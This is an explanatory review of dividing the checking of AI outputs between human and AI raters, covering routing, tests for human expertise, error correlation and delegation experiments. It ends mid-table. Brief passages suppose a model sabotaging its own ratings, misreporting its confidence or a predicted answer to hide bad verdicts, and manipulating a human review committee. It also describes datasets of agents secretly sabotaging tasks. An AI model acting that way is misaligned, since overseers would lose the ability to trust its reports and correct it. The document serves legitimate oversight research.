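# Dividing oversight work between humans and models by who knows what

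## What it means to divide the checking of AI systems

Evaluating an AI system means judging what it produces: whether an answer is true, whether a program works, whether a plan would cause harm. Human raters do part of this work, and AI raters do a growing part. An AI rater is any model that judges the output of an AI system; many papers call it an LLM (large language model) judge. Humans and models tend to make mistakes on different items, where an item is an output, or part of one, that needs a verdict. An organisation that could tell which of them to trust on each item would check AI output more accurately than humans or models could alone.

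### Why AI outputs need checking

Developers need verdicts at several stages. Verdicts given during training shape the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, raters compare or score outputs, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters preferred, so a rating mistake carries over into the model's later answers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, warn that unreliable supervision rewards behaviour that looks good without being good. The stages after training are audits before release, monitoring during use and the investigation of incidents. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats these three tasks as the core of oversight. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgement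 at every stage, from the choice of training data to the supervision of systems in use.

### The limits of human raters and of AI raters

There is not enough human judgement to cover all of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people cannot approve every action in the long chains that AI agents carry out by themselves. Even a single transcript can take extensive research to review thoroughly, and this is often feasible only with AI help, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of conversations between users and chatbots. Experts are also expensive. Oncologists who label medical answers can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026). In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) addresses the cost by having an AI rater score everything and human raters score only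 a sample, with more human ratings where the AI's scores predict theirs poorly. That design suits a developer who wants a reliable average, but it does not determine who should judge any particular item.

Human raters also make many mistakes. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the same questions on knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. On the 952 test items, the model scored 68.9% and the majority vote of the human raters scored 49.9%. The raters were lay people recruited online, so the result doesn't show how specialists would have scored. Bad questions are unlikely to explain such errors in general. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of how reliably models answer, a reviewer examined 248 wrong human answers and attributed 244 of them to the rater rather than to the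 question or the answer key.

Despite numbers like these, AI raters have known faults that weigh against leaving the whole job to them. These include favoring answers in a certain position, long answers and their own writing. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that AI raters' scores for wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with the raw length of a response, against 0.44 for human raters. An AI rater can also judge one part of an output well and another part badly. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared an AI rater with human experts on literature reviews. The two agreed moderately well on whether a draft covered the expected papers. On overall usefulness, the experts ranked human drafts first, while the AI rater gave human writers a score of 310 and GPT-5.2 a score of 2490, on an Elo scale like the one for chess players. For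 this reason, much of the research works with evaluation subtasks, which are parts of judging an output that can be answered separately, such as checking a single factual claim.

A second AI rater helps less than one might hope because models share mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) study false agreement, in which two models accept the same false claim and so neither raises an alarm. Its frequency equals the product of the two error rates plus a term that grows with the correlation between the errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the first model also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, the figure rises to 5%, even though neither model's accuracy has changed. In their experiments with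 15 openly available models, up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false.

Choosing the second model from another company is a weak remedy for shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models, which are the ones people want as raters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found AI raters from different providers about as correlated as those from the same one. Adding human raters seems to help more. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 for human–model pairs. Always picking the right answer when either source offered it would give 74.9% accuracy with the two models, and between 78.1% and 79.1% with one model and the human raters.

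Some reasons to keep people involved have little to do with present accuracy. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, point out that a sufficiently capable model might sabotage its ratings, and that human values change, so somebody has to keep asking people what they want. The argument from values is disputable, because a model might learn to predict what a panel of people would decide. Even then, someone would have to compare the predictions with what real people say.

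This research field has two names. The older is *scalable oversight*, for which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions: using limited human oversight effectively in training (Amodei and colleagues, 2016), and supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills (Bowman and colleagues, 2022). Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer *amplified oversight*, because "scalable" can also mean covering a large number of inputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the core idea as using the AI system to make the reasons for its output clear to its overseers, generally with humans still in the loop. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no known documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

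### Routing and assistance

People divide the work in the hope of complementarity, which means that humans and models together judge more accurately than the better of the two alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) already applied this standard to teams of one person and one AI, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats it as a yes-or-no property that a team has only if its error is lower than both individual errors. If a human scores 64% alone, an AI rater 80% and the pair 78%, the human has gained 14 points, but the pair lacks complementarity because the AI does better alone. Putting a person next to a model does not produce complementarity by default. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) relays the advice to name the source of complementarity in each case, such as access to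 different information or a different understanding of the world.

An organisation can combine human and model evaluators in two main ways. Routing sends each item to either a human or a model, and that evaluator's answer is final. Jain and colleagues call this hybridization. Routing is called deferral when the model itself passes an item to a human instead of answering it. Assistance gives a human rater material produced by a model, such as search results, a critique or a proposed verdict, but the human still decides. An organisation can use both, as Jain and colleagues did in a fact-checking study that routed items by the AI's confidence and then assisted the humans who received the uncertain ones.

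The difference matters because the two methods fail on different items. Under pure routing, the human and the model work separately and the final verdict comes from one of them, so routing cannot correct an item that both get wrong. It also depends on choosing the right evaluator for each item. Many routing rules choose by confidence, so they need calibration, which means that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. For example, answers given at 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. Calibration depends on metaknowledge, an evaluator's knowledge of what it does and does not know.

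Assistance has no such fixed limit, because a human who reads the model's evidence may reach a correct verdict that neither would have reached alone. But reading the evidence also changes some answers that would have been right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to over-reliance. Aviation experiments found this bias long before language models existed. Under-reliance is the opposite, rejecting or ignoring a model's output when it is right.

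To score any of this, researchers need a gold label for each item, the answer they treat as correct. Jain and colleagues used the majority verdict of three raters specially trained in fact-checking as the gold label. A gold label can be wrong, and it then counts against whichever rater got the item right.

### An example with 100 items

Suppose a human rater and an AI rater judge the same 100 items without seeing each other's answers, and the gold labels give this result:

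| | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| AI wrong | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The AI scores 80 and the human 64, but the human can still add value by being right on nine items that the AI gets wrong. Xu and colleagues call such items the complementarity region. A perfect router, one that always picked the correct answer when either rater had it, would score 80 + 9 = 89. Both raters are wrong on the remaining 11 items, so no router can exceed the AI's accuracy plus the complementarity region.

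Real routers are not perfect. Say that one sends 20 items to the human and leaves 80 with the AI. Of the 20, six are items that only the human gets right and four are items that only the AI gets right. On the other ten, both are right or both are wrong, so it makes no difference who answers. Shi and colleagues give the general formula, which in words is:

accuracy with routing = AI accuracy + human-only-right items sent to the human − AI-only-right items sent to the human

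Here that comes to 80 + 6 − 4 = 82, a gain of only two points even though the router found two thirds of the complementarity region.

The missing seven points all come from misassignments, in which an item goes to an evaluator who judges it wrongly when the other would have judged it correctly. The AI kept three items that only the human would have judged correctly, and the human received four that only the AI would have judged correctly. Both evaluators would misjudge another 11 items, so no assignment could have prevented those errors.

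Reaching 82 takes some skill in choosing which items go to the human. Twenty items picked at random would on average include 1.8 that only the human gets right and five that only the AI gets right, so accuracy would fall to about 77. Only one of the two raters is right on 34 items, and the human is right on just nine of those, about one in four. A router has to find a subset in which the human is right on more than half of such items, or it will lower accuracy.

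The averages do not show whether such a subset exists. With the AI at 80 and the human at 64, the complementarity region can contain anywhere from zero to 20 items, depending on how far their errors overlap, so the ceiling can be anywhere from 80 to 100. A less accurate human can be a more useful partner. Someone who scores 50 but is right on 15 of the AI's 20 mistakes raises the ceiling to 95. The value of the pairing depends on where the errors fall and whether anyone can identify the items that only the human gets right, and neither can be inferred from which evaluator is better on average.

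Shi and colleagues collected human and AI verdicts on 3,957 items from eight safety-related datasets. Claude Sonnet scored 65.3% and panels of three unassisted humans scored 62.5%. The complementarity region, the share of items that the AI got wrong and the humans got right, was 12.7%, so a perfect router, which sends every item to whichever rater is right, would reach 78.0%. But they had deliberately picked datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. The region is more limited on easier material because it can't exceed the AI's error rate. If an AI rater is right 98% of the time, humans can add at most two percentage points. Xu and colleagues found a region of 8.9%, and their best routing rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in their study. *Who Should I Trust* (2023), an earlier experiment on decisions made with AI advice, found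 that teams beat both the human and the AI alone by only about 3 to 4%, and attributed this partly to a similarly small region.

Dividing evaluation work between humans and models requires a way to assign each item before the right answer is known and a way to notice afterwards if it went to the wrong evaluator. Both are easy to check in an experiment with gold labels, but most items in everyday use have none, and the verdict on a misassigned item looks like any other.

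## Measuring whether one evaluator knows something the other does not

The complementarity region is the set of items that only the human gets right, but it can be large even when the human knows nothing about them. On yes-or-no items, a person who flips a coin is right on about half of an AI rater's mistakes, so if the AI is wrong on 20 items out of 100, the region will contain about ten. Before an organisation sends work to people, it needs to know whether their verdicts contain information that the AI's verdicts lack.

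### Why comparing accuracy is not enough

An evaluator can be less accurate than another and still know something the other does not. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show this with a simulated example. The outcome to predict is

Y = X + U + noise

where X and U are two unrelated facts about a case. X lies anywhere between −2 and 2, and U between −1 and 1. An algorithm receives only X and makes the best use of it, which is to predict X itself. A human expert knows both X and U but uses them crudely. The expert adds 1 for each fact that is positive, subtracts 1 for each that is negative, and makes some random errors as well.

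The algorithm's mean squared error, the average squared distance between prediction and outcome, is 1.33. The expert's is 2.67, and rescaling the expert's predictions as well as possible lowers it only to 1.92. But the expert's predictions depend on U, which the algorithm has no data on. Someone who knows X can subtract the part of the expert's prediction that comes from X and use the rest as a rough clue to U. Adding the right proportion of this clue to the algorithm's prediction lowers the error from 1.33 to about 1.21.

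Another expert might react only to X, with the same random errors. This expert would add nothing to the algorithm, but under the same assumptions their mean squared error would also be 2.67. An organisation that looked only at accuracy would dismiss both experts and could not tell which one was useful.

### ExpertTest

Alur and colleagues designed a statistical test, ExpertTest, to tell such experts apart. Its null hypothesis is that the outcome Y and the expert's prediction Ŷ are independent given X. In other words, for someone who already knows X, the expert's prediction gives no further clue to the outcome. The test has five steps:

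1. Find pairs of cases that are identical in X, or as similar as possible.
2. Flip a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two predictions and leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Repeat the coin flips many times, for instance 1,000, to create 1,000 artificial datasets.
4. Calculate the expert's error in the real data and in each artificial dataset.
5. Count how often the expert does at least as well in the artificial data as in the real data. This share is roughly the p-value.

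An expert who has only X cannot distinguish two cases with the same X, so swapping the expert's predictions for those cases should be as likely to improve accuracy as to reduce it. If the real predictions are more accurate than nearly all of the swapped versions, the expert must have used something other than X.

In simulations of the example above with 1,000 cases, the test detected the expert's use of U in 94% of runs at the usual 5% significance threshold. When the researchers also matched the pairs on U, so that the expert had no private information left, the test gave a false alarm in 3% of runs.

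The test needs close pairs and a fair amount of data. In another simulation, with 500 cases and three features, the researchers put every case into a pair. Many of the paired cases differed too much, and the test gave a false alarm every time. In a simulation where X gave no clue to the outcome, 1,200 cases were enough to detect an expert with about 60% accuracy. With 200 cases, the expert needed about 75% accuracy to be detected.

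### Doctors and a risk score

The researchers then applied ExpertTest to 3,617 emergency-room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to admit each patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, supports this decision by combining nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient went on to need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or came back after an early discharge, and a discharge as correct if none of these happened.

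By this standard the doctors were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 7, and no one else, would have been right 79% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, who were being cautious. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% turned out to need it, and so caught 99% of the serious cases. The score rule would have caught 73%.

For ExpertTest, the researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts. In most pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions changed nothing, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both had the same outcome. In 42 pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed it and sent home the one who did not. The reverse happened in only two pairs. The p-value was below 0.001. No algorithm that uses only these nine facts could have told the patients in those pairs apart. Doctors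 can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

This is strong evidence that the doctors knew something extra, but it comes from 44 informative pairs, and it doesn't identify the patients for whom a doctor's opinion matters most.

The same method could work for AI raters if outputs were paired by score, since two AI outputs are almost never identical. Alur and colleagues note that X can also be the prediction of a particular algorithm. When they paired patients by risk score alone, they got a similar result, with 36 informative pairs in the doctors' favour and three against. An organisation could likewise pair outputs that received the same score from its AI rater and swap the human verdicts. A positive result would show that people add information to this AI rater's scores, but not necessarily to those of every model that could read the same text.

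### Cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart

To assign work, one needs to know in which cases humans know something the model doesn't. Exact matching helps little with this because the groups it produces can be very small. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, a follow-up on the same patients, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of them into groups whose members had identical values. Most of the 669 groups had only a handful of people.

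Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use broader groups. They call a group of cases indistinguishable for a set of algorithms if, within the group, no algorithm's prediction covaries more than negligibly with the outcome. The algorithms may be good at identifying which group a case belongs to, but they cannot rank the cases inside it. If human predictions do covary with the outcome within such a group, people know something that none of these algorithms' predictions capture.

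A larger covariance also means that the human's prediction can reduce error more. Within the group, a linear formula that uses only the human's prediction has a lower squared error than any algorithm in the set, by at least four times the squared covariance, minus a small tolerance. Suppose half the outputs in a group are faulty, and a human rater correctly judges 70% of the faulty outputs and 70% of the sound ones. The covariance is 0.1, so the squared error falls by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

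The researchers tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, which eight leading algorithms and three radiologists had checked for a collapsed lung. The radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well overall. All eight algorithms answered yes on 148 of the X-rays. In this group, the radiologists correctly cleared 19% to 48% of the patients who did not have the condition, but missed 7% to 27% of those who did. All three radiologists' answers correlated more strongly with the gold label than any algorithm's did. The gold label was the majority vote of five other radiologists, which may have slightly favoured the human judges.

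Even so, handing these X-rays to a radiologist would hardly have reduced errors. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so always answering yes was right 71.6% of the time. Two of the radiologists were right 72.3% of the time and the third 65.5%. The radiologists had extra information, but using their answers instead of the algorithms' would have wasted most of it because they also made new mistakes.

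### Putting a value on the extra information

Whether such information is worth having depends on what each kind of error costs. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, therefore measure information by its payoff. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of verdicts goes with each outcome and always takes the action with the best expected payoff. R(D) is the payoff this decision-maker can expect from one evaluator's decisions D alone. R(D ∪ V) is the payoff with an additional signal V, such as another evaluator's verdicts. The *agent-complementary information value* is the difference:

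ACIV(V; D) = R(D ∪ V) − R(D)

The researchers explain payoffs with an umbrella. Getting wet costs 100, and carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 50. Suppose that releasing a faulty AI output also costs 100 and holding back a sound one costs 50. An AI rater has approved 100 outputs, of which 20 are in fact faulty. A human rater then checks the same outputs:

| | Faulty | Sound | Cost of releasing them | Cost of holding them back |
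|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human objects | 12 | 20 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Human approves | 8 | 60 | 800 | 3,000 |
| All outputs | 20 | 80 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

Without the human, the best policy is to release everything, at a cost of 2,000. With the human's verdicts, holding back the 32 outputs the human objected to and releasing the rest lowers the cost to 1,000 + 800 = 1,800. The human's information is therefore worth 200, or 2 per output, even though the human is right on only 72 of these outputs and the AI on 80.

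If withholding a sound output is as bad as releasing a faulty one, the human's information is of no use. Of the 32 outputs that the human objected to, 20 are sound, so the best policy is still to release all 32. The information would be useful to an organisation that mainly fears releasing faulty outputs.

The information value is an upper limit, because real people and organisations do not combine verdicts perfectly. It can also show what an evaluator is missing. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) applied an earlier version of the method to recognising deepfakes, which are AI-manipulated videos. Of seven visible features, a flickering face would have added the most to people's judgements and the least to the AI's, because people largely overlooked this feature and the AI already used it well.

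### How much correlation a team can afford

Another way to look for extra knowledge is to measure how closely two evaluators' judgements move together. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out what this correlation does to a team. In their model, a human and a machine each give every possible answer a score, and a formula combines the scores. An evaluator's ability is how far the score of the right answer tends to stand out. A higher correlation ρ between the human's and the machine's scores makes the team less accurate as long as

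ρ < ability of the weaker evaluator ÷ ability of the stronger one

When the correlation between the two evaluators equals the ratio of the weaker one's ability to the stronger one's, the formula gives the team exactly the accuracy of the stronger evaluator, so the weaker one contributes nothing. A person with half the machine's ability stops helping at a correlation of 0.5, and one with 80% of its ability stops helping at 0.8. Above this limit the team can in theory improve again, because a weak evaluator who shares the stronger one's errors can help to estimate and subtract them. But this requires very good estimates of both abilities and of the correlation.

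The researchers measured these correlations on 4,800 images, with noise added to make them harder to recognise. The correlation was about 0.4 between a human and a machine, about 0.7 between two humans, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. At 0.4, their formula implies that an equally able partner increases the team's ability by about 20%. A partner with 80% of the stronger one's ability adds 9%, and a partner with half of it adds less than 1%, so a much weaker partner is of little use even if it makes different errors.

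Unlike the previous section, Steyvers and colleagues call a human–machine team complementary if it beats both a team of two humans and a team of two machines, but such a team may not beat the better evaluator alone in every setting. Their image classifiers were also much simpler than today's AI raters. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the model, including its correlation term, to language models.

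### AI raters that share the errors of the model they check

The correlation matters most when the AI rater resembles the model whose work it is checking. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studies how this resemblance affects the rater's verdicts.

They first needed a measure of similarity that accuracy would not distort. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts this expected agreement:

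CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA is zero for models with unrelated errors and rises as they make more of the same mistakes. It counts two models that choose different wrong answers as disagreeing, and it takes into account how much probability each model gives to each answer.

Nine AI raters judged other models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models resemble accurate raters, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One rater, Qwen2.5-72B, judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions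 (51% versus 41%).

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact figures may no longer hold, but if the trend has continued, the overlap will have grown. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and shows a correlation, which does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

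One of their experiments suggests that even a weaker model can know things a stronger one doesn't. They trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, and the strong models improved more on tasks where the two made different errors. For comparison, they also trained strong models on the correct answers. On questions that these models got wrong and the weak models got right, the strong models trained on the weak models' answers were right 42% of the time.

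### What people and models tend to know

The measures above can show that an evaluator has extra knowledge, but finding out what it consists of means reading the items. Xu and colleagues did this for the questions on which their human raters and GPT-5-mini disagreed. The clearest patterns came from three of their datasets:

| Material | People right, model wrong | Model right, people wrong |
|---|---|---|
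| Factual questions (FACTS Search) | One simple search is enough, such as for the oldest film Catherine Deneuve produced | Several facts have to be linked, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born |
| Chats with an AI tutor that may have a hidden aim (Hidden Agenda) | Social engineering, such as coaxing the user to find a researcher's email address | Technical threats, such as suspicious links that look like learning material |
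| Records of AI agents that may be sabotaging a task (SHADE-Arena) | Fraud familiar from everyday life, such as manipulation on social media | Sabotage within routine work, such as wrong amounts in an allocation |

People seem to recognise bad intentions that resemble ones they have seen before, and the model seems better at checking each step against the instructions. In SHADE-Arena, people and the model disagreed on 60% of the records, so dividing the work well could make a large difference there.

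These patterns are tentative. In FACTS Search, people were right and the model wrong on only 12 questions. In Hidden Agenda, the model was wrong on 15 of the 100 chats, so the pattern for social engineering comes from 15 cases at most. The researchers also found the patterns by reading items after they knew who had been right, which makes it easy to see a pattern in chance results. And security specialists might well have noticed the suspicious links that the lay raters missed.

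Some of the human advantage may also come from access to information rather than skill. The raters could search the web, whereas the researchers describe the model as relying on what it had learned in training. For a question that one search can answer, the search result plays the role of U in the equation above. Giving the model a search tool might remove that advantage. It would be harder to give the model an ability to sense manipulation by adding a tool.

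### Are people right about their own values by definition?

Human values might be one area where people don't need such a test. Jain and colleagues want to keep asking people about their values because those values change. A stronger version of their argument is that people are right about human values by definition, because a value is only a human value if people hold it. On this view, if no human would approve of an AI's action, even after careful thought, the action conflicts with human values regardless of what a model predicts.

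Critics object that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a good enough model could predict its verdict before it met. The meeting would then add nothing, and it might do harm, since an AI could manipulate the members. People's answers can also depend on a question's wording or on what they have recently read, so it is not always clear which answer expresses their values.

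The argument from definition is convincing about where the gold label comes from, but it doesn't establish that any particular person is the best judge of that label. Suppose the gold label is the verdict of a large panel after a long discussion. A single hired rater might agree with the panel 75% of the time, and a model 85%. The rater is human but is not the panel, so whether the rater adds anything to the model is an open question, as it was for the doctors. ExpertTest could answer it by pairing items for which the model makes the same prediction, swapping the rater's verdicts within each pair, and checking whether the swapped verdicts match the panel's less well.

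The objection also has weaknesses, even if people regularly check the model's predictions against real answers. A model might predict the committee's answer correctly but report a different one, and a good record on old questions is limited evidence about new ones. Here X is what people had said by the time the model was trained. U is what they have come to want since then, or what they think about a situation nobody had put to them, and the model can only guess at it from X.

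Human answers are therefore most valuable on new kinds of cases and on questions where opinion is changing. On settled questions, a model that has repeatedly matched human panels could do most of the rating, while people check a sample to see whether its predictions still hold.

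## Whether people and models know what they know

If a test shows that human raters know things an AI rater does not, someone still has to decide which items the humans get. People could keep the items they feel sure about and leave the rest to the model, or the model could choose. Either way, the choice comes before anyone knows the right answer, so how good the choice is depends on how well the chooser can judge their own ability.

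### Delegation by people and by an AI

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) compared the two arrangements in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. The task was to classify 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals by choosing one of ten possible answers. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image classifier whose score for each answer serves as an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The people were 449 online workers without special training, who earned five cents for each correct answer.

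One group classified every image alone. Another group could also press a button to delegate an image to the AI. These people knew the AI's overall accuracy but did not see its answers, and they earned five cents for each correct answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's. In the third arrangement, the AI delegated to people, which is a form of deferral. It kept an image if its best answer scored at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise handed the image to a person.

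| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People delegating to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI delegating to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect assignment | 89.9% |

Only delegation by the AI beat the AI alone. People with the button did not do significantly better than people without it, and they would have scored 77% by pressing it for every image. Delegating raised the AI's accuracy by ten percentage points, out of the 12.9 that a perfect assignment would have added. The AI gained even from weak partners, as only three of the 146 people in this group would have made it less accurate. The exact threshold mattered little, since any value between 65% and 81% gave an accuracy above 84%.

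However, the researchers calculated the 87% after people in the third group had classified all 100 images, by working out which ones the AI would have handed to them. Someone who received only the images that were hard for the AI might tire of them, or might take more care over each one.

The AI could delegate well because its scores were informative. They averaged 76.9%, close to its actual accuracy of 77% on the 100 images. The researchers tested whether this depended on familiar material in another experiment, using images at a lower resolution than the AI was used to. The AI's accuracy fell to 54%, and people working alone reached 48%. When the AI delegated every image with a score below 50% to people, accuracy still rose to about 63%, while people who could delegate to the AI reached only 51%.

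Letting the AI choose takes some control away from people, as Fügener and colleagues acknowledge. This loss matters more in oversight than in sorting photographs, because a model could hide a bad verdict from human raters by reporting high confidence.

### Why people delegated badly

One obvious possible explanation is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms. Earlier experiments had found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing a mistake. People might also lack a good strategy or not know which images they were getting wrong.

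To separate these explanations, the researchers asked another 453 people to rate their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers told a second group to delegate every image they rated below 4. For a third group, the computer applied this rule automatically.

| | Images delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
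| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People who received the rule delegated more than twice as many images as people who didn't, and about as many as the computer did when it enforced the rule. People with a strong dislike of algorithms probably wouldn't have done this. In all three groups, people were more likely to delegate images they felt unsure about. Even when the computer enforced the rule, accuracy was not significantly higher than the 77% the AI achieved alone.

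The researchers blame poor metaknowledge. People's certainty closely followed difficulty on images that at least 70% of people could classify, but barely varied on harder ones. In the free-choice group, the fitted trend implies an average certainty of 2.7 for an image that nobody could classify, 2.9 for one that 70% could, and 3.9 for one that everybody could. People therefore had little idea which of the hard images to keep.

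People's certainty did partly predict their accuracy. In the free-choice group, they were right on 43% of the images they kept at certainty 1, 52% at certainty 2, 68% at certainty 3 and 87% at certainty 4. The enforced rule gained so little because people were mostly certain about images that the AI could also classify. They kept about two thirds of the images, and the total score was only half a point above the AI's, so they must have been less than one point more accurate on those images than the AI would have been.

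One result weakens the case against algorithm aversion. When the computer enforced the rule, people reported higher certainty than the free-choice group did, especially on hard images. The researchers suspect that some people exaggerated their certainty to keep images for themselves.

Feedback did not help either. In another experiment with 289 people, some saw the right answer and the AI's answer after every image. They delegated 12.4% of the images, compared with 12.0% among those without feedback, and scored 54.4% compared with 53.4%. Both groups were less accurate than the earlier participants, which the researchers link to a general decline in the quality of online work during the pandemic. Their lower accuracy gave them even more reason to delegate, since the AI would have scored 77%.

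### Whether explanations help

Telling people how the AI works seems to help more than telling them how often it is right. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which professionals could delegate predictions to an AI. In the first, 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of four flats from eight facts, such as floor space and year of construction. A prediction counted as accurate if it came within 10% of the real asking price. Before starting, one group saw charts of how each fact affected the AI's predictions on average, and the other saw no explanation. Neither group learned how accurate the AI was.

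Agents without the charts expected to be right 54.2% of the time and were right 10.8% of the time. Agents with the charts expected to be right 43.7% of the time and were right 14.4% of the time. The charts reduced the agents' overconfidence from 43.3 to 29.3 percentage points. About three quarters of that reduction came from lower confidence and the rest from higher accuracy, though the difference in accuracy could easily be chance. The agents' opinion of the AI did not change significantly.

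Because the agents judged their own ability better, they delegated more often and more effectively. The second experiment tested whether the effect carried over to another field by asking 200 finance and insurance professionals to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. The effect appeared mainly when the charts showed that the AI reasoned differently from the participant. For example, a loan officer who learns that the AI gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new client may start to doubt her own judgement of new clients.

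That doubt is useful only if it is justified. If the AI has learned a false pattern, an explanation of that pattern could lead a competent person to hand the AI cases they would have got right. Even after seeing the charts, the agents expected to be right three times as often as they were. Charts of this kind suit a model with eight inputs, but no comparable set exists for a language model that judges a whole essay or a long record of an agent's actions.

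### How to get a confidence score from a language model

An image classifier produces scores as part of classifying an image, but getting a usable score from an AI rater takes an extra step, which can be done in several ways.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a verdict and the probability that the verdict is right. This requires almost nothing extra and works with any model, but models often give high, round numbers to easy and hard items alike. If the verdict is one word, such as "true" or "false", developers who can see the model's internal probabilities can instead use the probability that the model gave to that word. Many companies do not offer access to these internal probabilities.

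Another method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its answers, and measure how often the answers agree. If an AI rater labels a claim false in eight out of ten runs, its confidence in that label is 80%. Ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one.

Counting agreement is harder when the model answers in its own words. Suppose an AI rater checks a claim about when a bridge opened by answering that question itself ten times. Seven answers give the year 1932, each in a different sentence, two give 1930 and one gives 1923. A program that compared the sentences would find ten different answers. *Semantic entropy* avoids this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing, usually with the help of another model, and then measuring how widely the answers spread across the groups:

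H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is about 1.16. It would be zero if all ten answers meant the same thing and 3.32 if each meant something different, so high entropy means low confidence. For yes-or-no verdicts, the method adds nothing to simple agreement, because with only two groups both measures rank items in the same order.

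Repeated sampling and semantic entropy both measure how consistent a model's answers are. A model that has learned a false date will repeat it ten times out of ten and receive a perfect score. These methods are good at finding questions the model answers inconsistently but poor at finding errors it repeats every time, which are the errors a human rater would be most useful for catching.

### Calibration and discrimination

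A good confidence score needs both calibration and discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Psychologists who study human confidence call this ability "resolution". *Knowing (Not) to Know* illustrates it with another loan officer, who believes, accurately, that she has judged two of three applicants correctly. Her calibration is good, but she is very confident about the incorrect judgement and one of the correct ones, and doubtful about the other correct one. If she delegates the case she doubts, she gives away a correct judgement and keeps the incorrect one.

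The same can happen with AI raters. Suppose three of them judge the same 100 items and give identical verdicts, with 80 right. Fifty items are easy, and the raters get 48 of them right. The other 50 are hard, and the raters get 32 right. They differ only in the confidence they report:

| | Confidence on easy items | Confidence on hard items | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
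| Rater B | 96% | 64% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Rater C | 99% | 90% | 94.5% | 0.75 |

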